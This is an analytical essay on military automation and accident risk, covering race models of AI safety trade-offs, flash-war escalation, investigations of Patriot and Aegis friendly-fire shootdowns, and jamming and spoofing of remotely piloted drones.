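He rejects the phrase "arms race" for this competition. Scholars usually reserve it for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast, often by more than 10% a year. In the 2020 fiscal year, American defence research on AI came to about $5 billion, or 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. He prefers "security dilemma", in which one country's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind.

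A bureaucracy that is slow overall can still rush testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's top acquisition official later called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

A worse case is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so it can take off like a helicopter. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

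Scharre adds that militaries tolerate a level of accidents that few civilian organisations would. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. Accidents accounted for almost 32% of all deaths in the US forces in that period.

The Osprey case shows that a military will skip safety tests under pressure, but that pressure came from a budget, not a foreign rival. The death figures cover all kinds of accidents, and accepting the dangers of soldiering is different from accepting a weapon that shoots at its own side. Scharre grants that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust and secure systems, but he claims that rivalry would make them accept more risk, and that this effect could be especially strong in wartime.

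Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions, such as cyber defence. As Altmann and Sauer report, he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, in which case "we'll have to make decisions on how we can best compete".

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) identifies two conditions under which war would encourage hasty deployment of AI. Making the systems safer has to reduce speed or capability, and that loss has to outweigh the military's preference for reliable, predictable systems. Horowitz and Scharre differ mainly over how often both conditions hold.

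### Models of a race

Economists and political scientists have studied this trade-off with formal models. In an early one, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

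A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams compete and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains δse/µ. It also adds δ to the chance of disaster whenever it wins, which costs it δ/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

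s = µ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety. When two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, or both learn each other's, the risk of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. A team takes more risks if it learns that it is weak or that its rival is close behind.

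Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states developing a military technology. They allow for luck, so the state with the better performance usually wins but not always:

chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)])

Here k is a state's performance (its capability minus its safety), and m is the race's "decisiveness", or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

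States gain more from lowering safety when decisiveness, m, is greater. If two states know they are equally capable and one lowers its safety level, s, by δ, its chance of winning rises by about mδ/4. Each unit of that chance is worth sη, where η is enmity. Lowering safety also reduces the state's expected payoff by δ/2, because it wins half the time. The gain and loss are equal when s is 2/(mη), again with a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, the states choose a safety level of 0.44 when m is 5 and 0.22 when m is 10.

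Whether openness reduces the risk also depends on m. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, while one that learns it is close may abandon caution to get ahead. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated, publishing both states' capabilities reduced the risk when m was below about 6 and increased it above that.

They also offer historical examples. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. This is a good example of a country racing against an imaginary lead, but it is weaker evidence for the model because it does not show that the Americans made their missiles less safe.

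Several assumptions in these models fit targeting systems poorly. One is that safety always reduces performance. Correcting a classifier that mistakes tractors for tanks improves both, because such mistakes also waste missiles. Testing and human approval conflict with performance more clearly, since both take time and approval also requires a radio link. Another assumption is that there is a single large prize, whereas targeting software usually improves through many small changes that rivals can copy.

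Perhaps most important, a disaster in these models hurts both sides equally, but fratricide hurts the careless side and helps its enemy. A military whose rival fields an unreliable weapon therefore has less reason to rush to match it than the models suggest. Accidental escalation fits the models much better, since it can harm both countries whichever one caused it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises further when the losing state's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

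A newer model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), offers a possible reason why dangerous conditions might not produce caution. In one version, firms remain exposed to danger even after they stop advancing a technology. They stop only when the proportional gain from going further is no larger than λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the existing danger per year, λ′ is the danger that going further would add, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If r is 0.05 and λ′ is 0.02, a firm in little danger (λ = 0.05) needs a gain above 20% to continue, while one in great danger (λ = 0.35) needs a gain above only 5%. The model is about firms, but an army that is losing heavily may reason in the same way, because a few more accidents change its prospects very little.

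Experiments on such races are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them to play companies racing each other. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Players who won or tied after choosing unsafe development could lose all their earnings, and the risk rose with the share of unsafe choices.

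Raising the maximum probability of that loss from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development, contrary to one of the researchers' preregistered predictions. This result also counts against the restraint argument, since the players themselves bore the risk. In unplanned analyses, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the main analysis but not in another. The players were also members of the public with small sums at stake, and no lives were at risk.

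### When autonomy pays

A single commander's choice is simpler than a race. Suppose an army can send drones against enemy vehicles under heavy jamming. If a person must approve each attack, many drones fail because they lose their link. 30% hit a proper target and 2% hit something they should not. If the drones select their own targets, 60% hit a proper target and 6% hit something they should not. These numbers are invented, but both sides of the debate expect drones that select their own targets to make more hits of both kinds.

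For every 100 drones, autonomy gives the army 30 more hits and four more wrong engagements. The army benefits overall if each wrong engagement harms it less than losing 7.5 hits (30/4) would.

The break-even cost changes with the circumstances, as two further sets of invented numbers show:

| Situation | With human approval, per 100 drones | With autonomy, per 100 drones | Autonomy pays if a wrong engagement costs less than |
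|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy jamming | 30 hits, 2 wrong | 60 hits, 6 wrong | 7.5 hits |
| No jamming | 55 hits, 2 wrong | 60 hits, 6 wrong | 1.25 hits |
| Heavy jamming, autonomous drones confined to a small area | 30 hits, 2 wrong | 50 hits, 3 wrong | 20 hits |

Without jamming, autonomy adds little, and an army with even a mild dislike of mistakes would reject it. Confining the drones to a small area makes autonomy easier to justify, even though they hit fewer targets. An army that fears accidents may therefore accept autonomy but restrict where the drones operate, instead of requiring approval for every attack.

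How much a mistake matters to an army also depends on how badly it needs the hits. Suppose that in a quiet month it considers one fratricide as bad as losing ten hits. If the front is about to collapse and each hit becomes twice as valuable, the same fratricide is only as bad as losing five. The army could therefore refuse autonomy in the quiet month and adopt it in the crisis, even though the weapon and its error rate had not changed.

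The calculation uses averages, so it leaves out the danger that many drones with the same fault will fail together. It also assumes that the army knows its error rates. If the true rate of wrong engagements under autonomy were 12% instead of 6%, the break-even point would fall from 7.5 hits to 3.

### Who bears the cost

An army considers the harm it suffers itself, which may be much smaller than the total harm. Friendly deaths reduce its strength and damage morale. Civilian deaths first harm the victims and their families, and an accidental escalation may harm two whole countries.

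Suppose that each wrong engagement does harm worth 20 hits. The army feels all of that harm when the victims are its own troops, but only a tenth of it, or two hits, when they are civilians. If a quarter of wrong engagements are against friendly troops and the rest are against civilians, the average harm the army feels is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.5 hits. That is below 7.5, so the army chooses autonomy. Counting the harm to everyone, the average is 20 hits, which is above 7.5, so autonomy is not worth it.

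With these numbers, the army would keep human approval only if friendly troops made up more than about 31% of the victims. Self-interest therefore protects people best where friendly forces are mixed in with the targets, and least when a weapon flies deep into enemy territory, where jamming and distance also make human approval hardest to maintain.

An army that kills civilians can lose local support, allies and sources of intelligence, and its officers may face prosecution. Laws and political pressure can make these consequences more severe. In the example, if the army treated each civilian engagement as equivalent to losing four hits instead of two, its average loss would rise to 8 and it would keep human approval. How far self-interest leads a military to keep control therefore depends partly on which harms outsiders penalize.

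### Flash war

Escalation is the risk that a single army can least control. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) warns of a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. It might begin with two navies' autonomous drones patrolling near each other in a crisis. One drone interprets a sharp turn by a drone from the other side as the start of an attack and fires. The other side's defences fire back and alert nearby units, which attack the launch site. Both navies could lose ships before any officer understands what has happened, and without either government having decided to fight.

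The events in this example could happen even if every weapon worked properly. Each side could test its own systems thoroughly and still miss the danger, because it cannot test them against the enemy's secret software. Sauer argues that nobody could fully train for, test or foresee the sequence of events that two such systems would produce together. This weakens the restraint argument, since a military that wants its weapons to work may be satisfied with weapons that work well on their own.

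The usual comparison is with the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down on the day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Automated trading programs contributed by reacting to one another's sales. The parallel with war is good in some respects. Like militaries, trading firms compete on speed and hide their methods from one another, and in 2010 their programs helped cause a crash that none of the firms wanted.

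Markets, however, have protections that battlefields lack. The fall in 2010 slowed after an exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can cancel a missile strike after it happens. A regulator can impose such protections on every trader, whereas Scharre points out that rival states would have to agree on them with no higher authority to enforce the agreement.

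Physical distance may make war safer than the comparison with financial trading implies. A trade takes a fraction of a second wherever the traders are, but weapons have to travel. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to cover 50 kilometres, and even nuclear missiles fired between the superpowers during the Cold War would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. Ships and aircraft also run out of ammunition. A chain of automated attacks across an ocean would leave people many chances to notice and stop it.

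This objection is strong against the idea of a whole war fought in seconds, but weaker against smaller clashes. Distance gives people time only if they notice the attack and can still recall the weapons or hold back the next ones. It offers little protection to forces that are already close together, since a missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers 50 kilometres in about 50 seconds. Cyberattacks and jamming need almost no travel time. The most likely version of a flash war is therefore a short local clash, or an exchange of cyberattacks, which leaders misread as a deliberate attack. People could then escalate it at human speed.

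Automation could also slow a crisis down. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that fighting at machine speed could increase unintended escalation, but they expect well-used autonomy to give leaders more time to decide. For example, a system that detects a missile launch sooner gives them longer to check whether the warning is real. The benefit depends on leaders using the extra time to think instead of letting another automated system use it.

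No known war has started this way, so the size of the risk is a matter of judgment. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce dangerous encounters between their navies. States could tell one another about the systems they deploy and explain accidents quickly. He acknowledges that this would be harder than under the older agreement, because an observer cannot see how autonomous a weapon is, and a government that blames its software for an attack may struggle to convince the victim.

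## What investigations of military accidents found

No automated weapon is known to have started a war, but automated air defences have killed friendly aircrew. These accidents are a direct test of the argument that accidents lead armed forces to cut back on automation, because the militaries involved suffered the losses themselves. If the argument is right, those militaries should have cut back afterwards.

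### The Tornado, March 2003

The American Patriot system defends troops and bases with radar-guided missiles. Its software classifies each object on the radar partly by how it flies. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which, like the HARM, home in on radars.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. A British board of inquiry worked out what happened next, and its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004):

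1. The second Tornado began its descent. Its flight path now matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
2. The Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No answer came.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.
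5. They launched a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado.

Several safeguards had already failed by then. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen did not know they needed the procedure for aircraft without working IFF. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. The battery's crew therefore had limited information about other aircraft in the air.

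The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

The board also criticised the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have. Investigators could find this fault because people had written the criteria down, which nobody does for a trained model.

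According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a separate investigation by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This weakens one part of the case for restraint, because Horowitz expects personal responsibility to make officers wary of unreliable weapons, but a military would not normally punish a crew for obeying its rules and believing its display.

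### The F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns. Its full report is classified, and the public summary describes only how the system misidentified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the F/A-18 case in more detail. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone switched them to "ready". On 2 April a battery's radar showed an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, possibly because Patriot radars close to one another were interfering. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready as a precaution. But the battery was in auto-fire mode,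 in which the software launches without a further command, and two missiles launched immediately. With no ballistic missile to hit, they homed in on the F/A-18, which was nearby.

With standby, the Army showed restraint by putting a human step back between the software and the launch within days of the first accident. The step failed because the officer who took it did not realise that, with auto-fire on, her order to prepare the battery to fire would make it fire.

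In a third incident, nobody was shot down. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing the radar. The Defense Science Board adds that the American aircrew had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. A system that wrongly treats friendly aircraft as targets can therefore draw fire on its own crew.

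The board found that the coalition's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, had performed very poorly. It had already failed in many training exercises, and the board said it was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. Although the military had every reason to want the system to work, it went to war knowing, as it had for years, that its main protection against fratricide did not work.

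### How rare faults become likely

Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion and probably stopped them all. Including the two aircraft, two of 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly forces. The rate per sortie was much lower. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1, according to the board. Iraq fired nine missiles and the Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, and the Patriots had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft, only two of 902 engagements, or 0.2%, would have been mistakes. Crews could reasonably have trusted the software in that kind of heavy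 missile attack, which is what it was designed for.

With so few engagements, 18% is a very rough measure of how Patriot would perform in another war. A standard 95% confidence interval for two failures in 11 engagements is about 2% to 52%. The 18% figure also leaves out every occasion when the software misclassified an aircraft and the crew held fire, because nobody has published a count of those.

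The Defense Science Board pointed out that with so many chances for a mistake, even very unlikely failures could lead to fratricide. About 60 Patriot batteries were watching the same sky, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each encounter carries a small and independent probability p of a shootdown, the chance of at least one in n encounters is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the chance is 63% over one million encounters and 95% over three million. To keep the chance below 5% over one million encounters, p would have to be lower than about one in 20 million.

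Real encounters are not independent. An aircraft with a broken transponder fails to respond to any battery it passes, while most other aircraft respond correctly all day. This makes the chance of at least one accident somewhat lower than the formula gives, but multiple accidents together more likely. Even so, a fault too rare to appear in any affordable test can be more likely than not to kill someone in a month of war.

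### Dhahran, where the system failed to fire

The deadliest Patriot failure occurred on 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, when the system did not launch a missile at an incoming Iraqi Scud. The Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Ding notes in *Machine Failing* that this was more than a third of all the American service members killed in the war.

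The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, traced the failure to the system's clock. The clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, like one third in decimal. The computer kept only the first 24 bits, which made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its clock was off by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar detected the missile, but the software looked for it in the wrong place, found nothing and dropped the track.

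The Army already knew about the problem because Israeli crews had reported two weeks earlier that their Patriots lost accuracy after running for eight hours. Programmers had written a correction by 16 February, and on 21 February the Army warned its units against "very long run times" without saying how many hours was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

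Ding blames the deaths on the distance between the soldiers and the software's developers, who had not expected anyone to run the system for so long. He argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the deaths. That goes too far, because restarting the computer reset the clock and took only a minute or so, and a warning to restart every eight hours would probably have been enough.

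The direction of the error matters for the restraint argument. Patriots fired by mistake killed three people in 2003, while 28 people died in 1991 when a Patriot failed to fire. Together, these accidents give an army reason to want a more reliable Patriot, but no obvious reason to want one that is slower or less ready to fire.

### Two American cruisers

In the two naval cases, people made the decision to fire. Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, identification and weapons control, and that can engage targets automatically.

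On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One of them had also reported a military identification (IFF) signal, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport as the airliner flew away.

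The computer had the correct information, but the crew, who were supposed to be the safeguard, got it wrong. Fogarty concluded that stress had led them to distort what they saw to fit the attack they expected. The captain had less than four minutes to decide from the time he first considered the aircraft a threat. The system's design also contributed, because the large screens in front of him did not show altitude. A sailor had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

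The cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake 36 years later. On the night of 21–22 December 2024 it was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which had just launched strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected. As jets returned to the carrier, the Gettysburg fired at two of them, both F/A-18 Super Hornets. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed just behind the other.

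The Navy released its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets appeared on the ship's system as "unknown". Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and that the sailors on watch did not know it was failing that night. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

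These failures closely resemble those behind the loss of the Tornado. Both crews expected missiles, had a poor picture of where friendly aircraft were, and relied on an IFF system that could not distinguish an enemy from a friend with broken equipment. The Gettysburg's captain had more people and more sources of information to help him than a Patriot crew does. The investigators therefore judged him more harshly, and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent".

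Human control limited the damage, but slowly. After someone in the air radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. In terms of Scharre's damage potential, the crew kept the rate of attack low, though the ship had plenty of missiles left. A fully automatic system with the same false picture could have fired at every jet in the landing pattern during those five minutes.

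The Navy described the accident differently to different audiences. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to a shortage of joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so anyone who read only the release would think human failures alone caused the accident. Yet an officer told TWZ that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet. The Navy also blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, including any punishments.

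How a military treats the people responsible for an accident may depend on who was harmed. The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain of command within about six weeks, although nobody was killed. Fogarty recommended no discipline for the captain of the Vincennes, and the Navy later gave him a medal for his period in command. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and gunboats were attacking the Vincennes at the time. But one would expect this contrast if armed forces feel the loss of their own aircraft more than the deaths of foreign civilians.

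### Friendly fire in 2026

The war between the United States and Iran has produced new cases, none of which investigators have publicly traced to automated identification. On 2 March 2026 three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones.

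New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compared the incident with the Patriot accidents. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. A pilot's mistake would be a different kind of failure from that of a battery in auto-fire mode, although the aircraft's computers may have misled the pilot. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service was listing all three jets as losses to friendly fire. The listing broadly settles who shot the jets down, but it doesn't explain why it happened.

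An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and its pilot ejected safely. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Report's *CENTCOM подтвердило, что американский F-16 был сбит* (2026) relayed a New York Times account that another American fighter may have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian missile. If so, the error was the same as in 2003 and 2024, but nothing public yet indicates whether a person or a computer made it.

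The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* (2026) quotes the new definition, which covers the same events as the old term. Anyone counting such accidents over time will now have to search for both terms.

Automated defences against small drones may produce more of these accidents, because the targets are cheap and the decision to fire is easier. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to destroy a drone near the Mexican border that turned out to belong to US Customs and Border Protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). The agency had not told the Pentagon that its drone would be there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs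 CBP drone in West Texas*. The reports do not describe how the operators identified the drone, but they suggest that the operators, like the Patriot crews, had not been told where friendly forces were.

### Petrov and the errors that people catch

Accident reports overstate how often people fail as a safeguard, because investigators rarely examine the occasions when someone correctly holds fire. The most famous of these was on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for a new satellite network built to detect American missile launches. The computers reported one launch and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellites' sensors.

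Petrov later said he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the system was new and distrusted it, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The Soviet Union published no inquiry, so the story rests mainly on interviews that Petrov and a retired general gave in the 1990s and later. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His report was one step in a longer process, and other officers might have stopped a mistaken response even if he had believed the warning.

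Petrov's situation was better than the Patriot crew's. American missiles would have taken many minutes to arrive, while the crew had about one minute and believed that the missile was aimed at them. Petrov also had ground radars as a second source of information, but the crew had no link to the wider air picture. Five missiles made no sense as a nuclear attack, whereas a single anti-radiation missile was just what a real attack on a radar would look like.

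The Patriot crew had one reason for doubt, because anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft and Iraq's air force was not flying. The British board found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats instead of Iraq's, and had not taught them to recognise false alarms. A crew with Petrov's suspicion of his equipment might have asked where the missile had come from. But a minute is very little time for that, and a crew that asked such questions under heavy missile attack could die in the meantime.

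Nobody knows how often soldiers make good decisions of this kind. Before CENTCOM gave its preliminary finding on the F-16, an unnamed US official said that near misses between friendly forces were common around the Strait of Hormuz, according to International Business Times UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026). The official said that American pilots had to fly close to drones and missiles, where it was "hard to tell what's what". If so, people or machines are preventing many fratricides, in near misses that investigators never examine. A fair comparison between human approval and automatic fire would need to include those near misses, as well as the real missiles that hesitant crews let through.

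### What the services changed

Militaries responded to most of these accidents by improving the equipment and the training, and left the automation in place:

| Accident | Main responses | Effect on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Research on decisions under stress, with new training; recommendations for better displays | No known reduction |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Corrected clock software | No reduction |
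| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Launchers on standby; British IFF checks after take-off and better cockpit warnings; advice to give operators more control | Some reduction during the war |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | More than $55 million of corrections to Aegis; 15 training initiatives | No reduction made public |

Three of the four accidents are weak tests of the restraint argument, so this record is weaker evidence against it than it appears. People aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg chose to fire, so taking authority away from the software would not have addressed the cause. At Dhahran the system failed to defend anyone. The 2003 case is the only one in which automation clearly contributed to the deaths of friendly forces, and it is also the one in which the military moved towards more human control.

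The Defense Science Board went further than the standby order. It described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and called for "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need an automatic design, so its view was more conditional than SpaceNews's summary that Patriot had too much autonomy. It expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with missiles and aircraft attacking together, but still wanted operators to have more control. That advice is not what one would expect if faster wars push people out of the decision, as the rival argument holds.

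The board's advice did not represent the Pentagon's position, however, and supervised automatic modes remained in service. Twelve years after the shootdowns, Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* reported that at least 30 countries had such defences, including Patriot and Aegis, and predicted that they would become more important. It also noted that the Patriot's operators had been close enough in 2003 to disable it by hand after a mistake. Operators of a weapon flying far away would have to rely on a radio link and on software that still responded to commands.

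The services also tended to act on known faults only after an accident. The IFF failures in exercises before 2003 did not lead to a repair, and neither did those on the Gettysburg in the weeks before it fired. In *Machine Failing*, John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could change its settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. If fear of accidents strongly restrained the services, they should have acted on the evidence they had before anyone died.

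Some of the fixes did not last or were never made. In 2005 the Pentagon planned to gradually turn Patriot into a new system called MEADS by about 2015, with better connections to other air defences. The board expected this to be difficult and advised keeping Patriot in good order in the meantime. In 2011 the United States decided not to buy MEADS. The board also heard briefings on Mode 5, the successor to the IFF that had performed badly in Iraq. American ships had Mode 5 by 2024, but investigators found, among other faults, that the Gettysburg's screens sometimes did not display it.

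## What hacking and jamming of remotely piloted systems show

In the accidents of 1988 to 2024, the enemy did not interfere with the weapon itself. In war, an enemy will try to make it fail. Remotely piloted systems are an obvious target because their pilots control them through signals that others can intercept, jam or imitate. If enemies mainly attack through these signals, militaries have a reason to use autonomous weapons, which can operate without them. But militaries also have a reason for restraint if autonomous weapons are easier to turn against their owners.

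### What the link carries

A remotely piloted aircraft depends on three streams of information: the pilot's commands, the video and instrument readings it sends back, and position data, which usually comes from navigation satellites such as GPS. The satellite signals are weak and easy to overpower.

An enemy who intercepts the video can see what the pilot sees. Jamming covers a signal with noise, so the receiver can no longer pick it out. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one that the receiver accepts. In a takeover, the most serious attack, the enemy takes control of the aircraft through false commands, false positions or access to the computers on the ground.

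A drone's response to jamming depends on its programming. Some drones fly on, and others return to the last place they had a good signal. A Ukrainian officer quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* says his unit switches its jammer on and off to keep such drones circling until they run out of fuel. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, the exploitation of a machine's predictable responses. It requires no access to the machine's software, so an autonomous weapon could be vulnerable to it too.

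### Stolen video and a captured drone

Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009) carried the opening of a Wall Street Journal report that militants in Iraq had watched live video from American Predator drones using $25.95 software. "Hack" overstated what they did, because the drones sent the video over an unprotected link. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected that the word made readers imagine militants commanding Predators and their missiles. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reported that officials had no evidence that anyone had interfered with control of the aircraft.

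The US military had reportedly known since the Bosnian war of the mid-1990s that outsiders could pick up drone video. An unnamed defence official quoted in *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) called the problem "an old issue that's been addressed", but the services had put up with it for years, as they had with the friend-or-foe equipment that failed in Iraq.

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, a stealth drone that the CIA had been flying. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an Iranian engineer working on the captured aircraft said that specialists had jammed the link to the pilot, which put the drone on autopilot. He said they then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran as if it were arriving at its base in Afghanistan. The two places were at almost the same altitude, and he blamed the small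 difference for damage to the drone's underside.

American officials blamed a malfunction. General Norton Schwartz, then head of the US Air Force, said the service knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it, but SecurityWeek reported that the Air Force would not release the details. Outside experts also doubted the engineer's story. They pointed out in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* that Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft, jam an encrypted signal at high altitude and send a false signal that the drone would accept. Most thought it more likely that the drone had broken down and glided to a rough landing.

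In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe a possible way around the encryption, although they consider Iran's claim highly questionable. If engineers had programmed the drone to fall back on unencrypted civilian GPS when it lost the military signal, Iran could have jammed the military signal and faked the civilian one.

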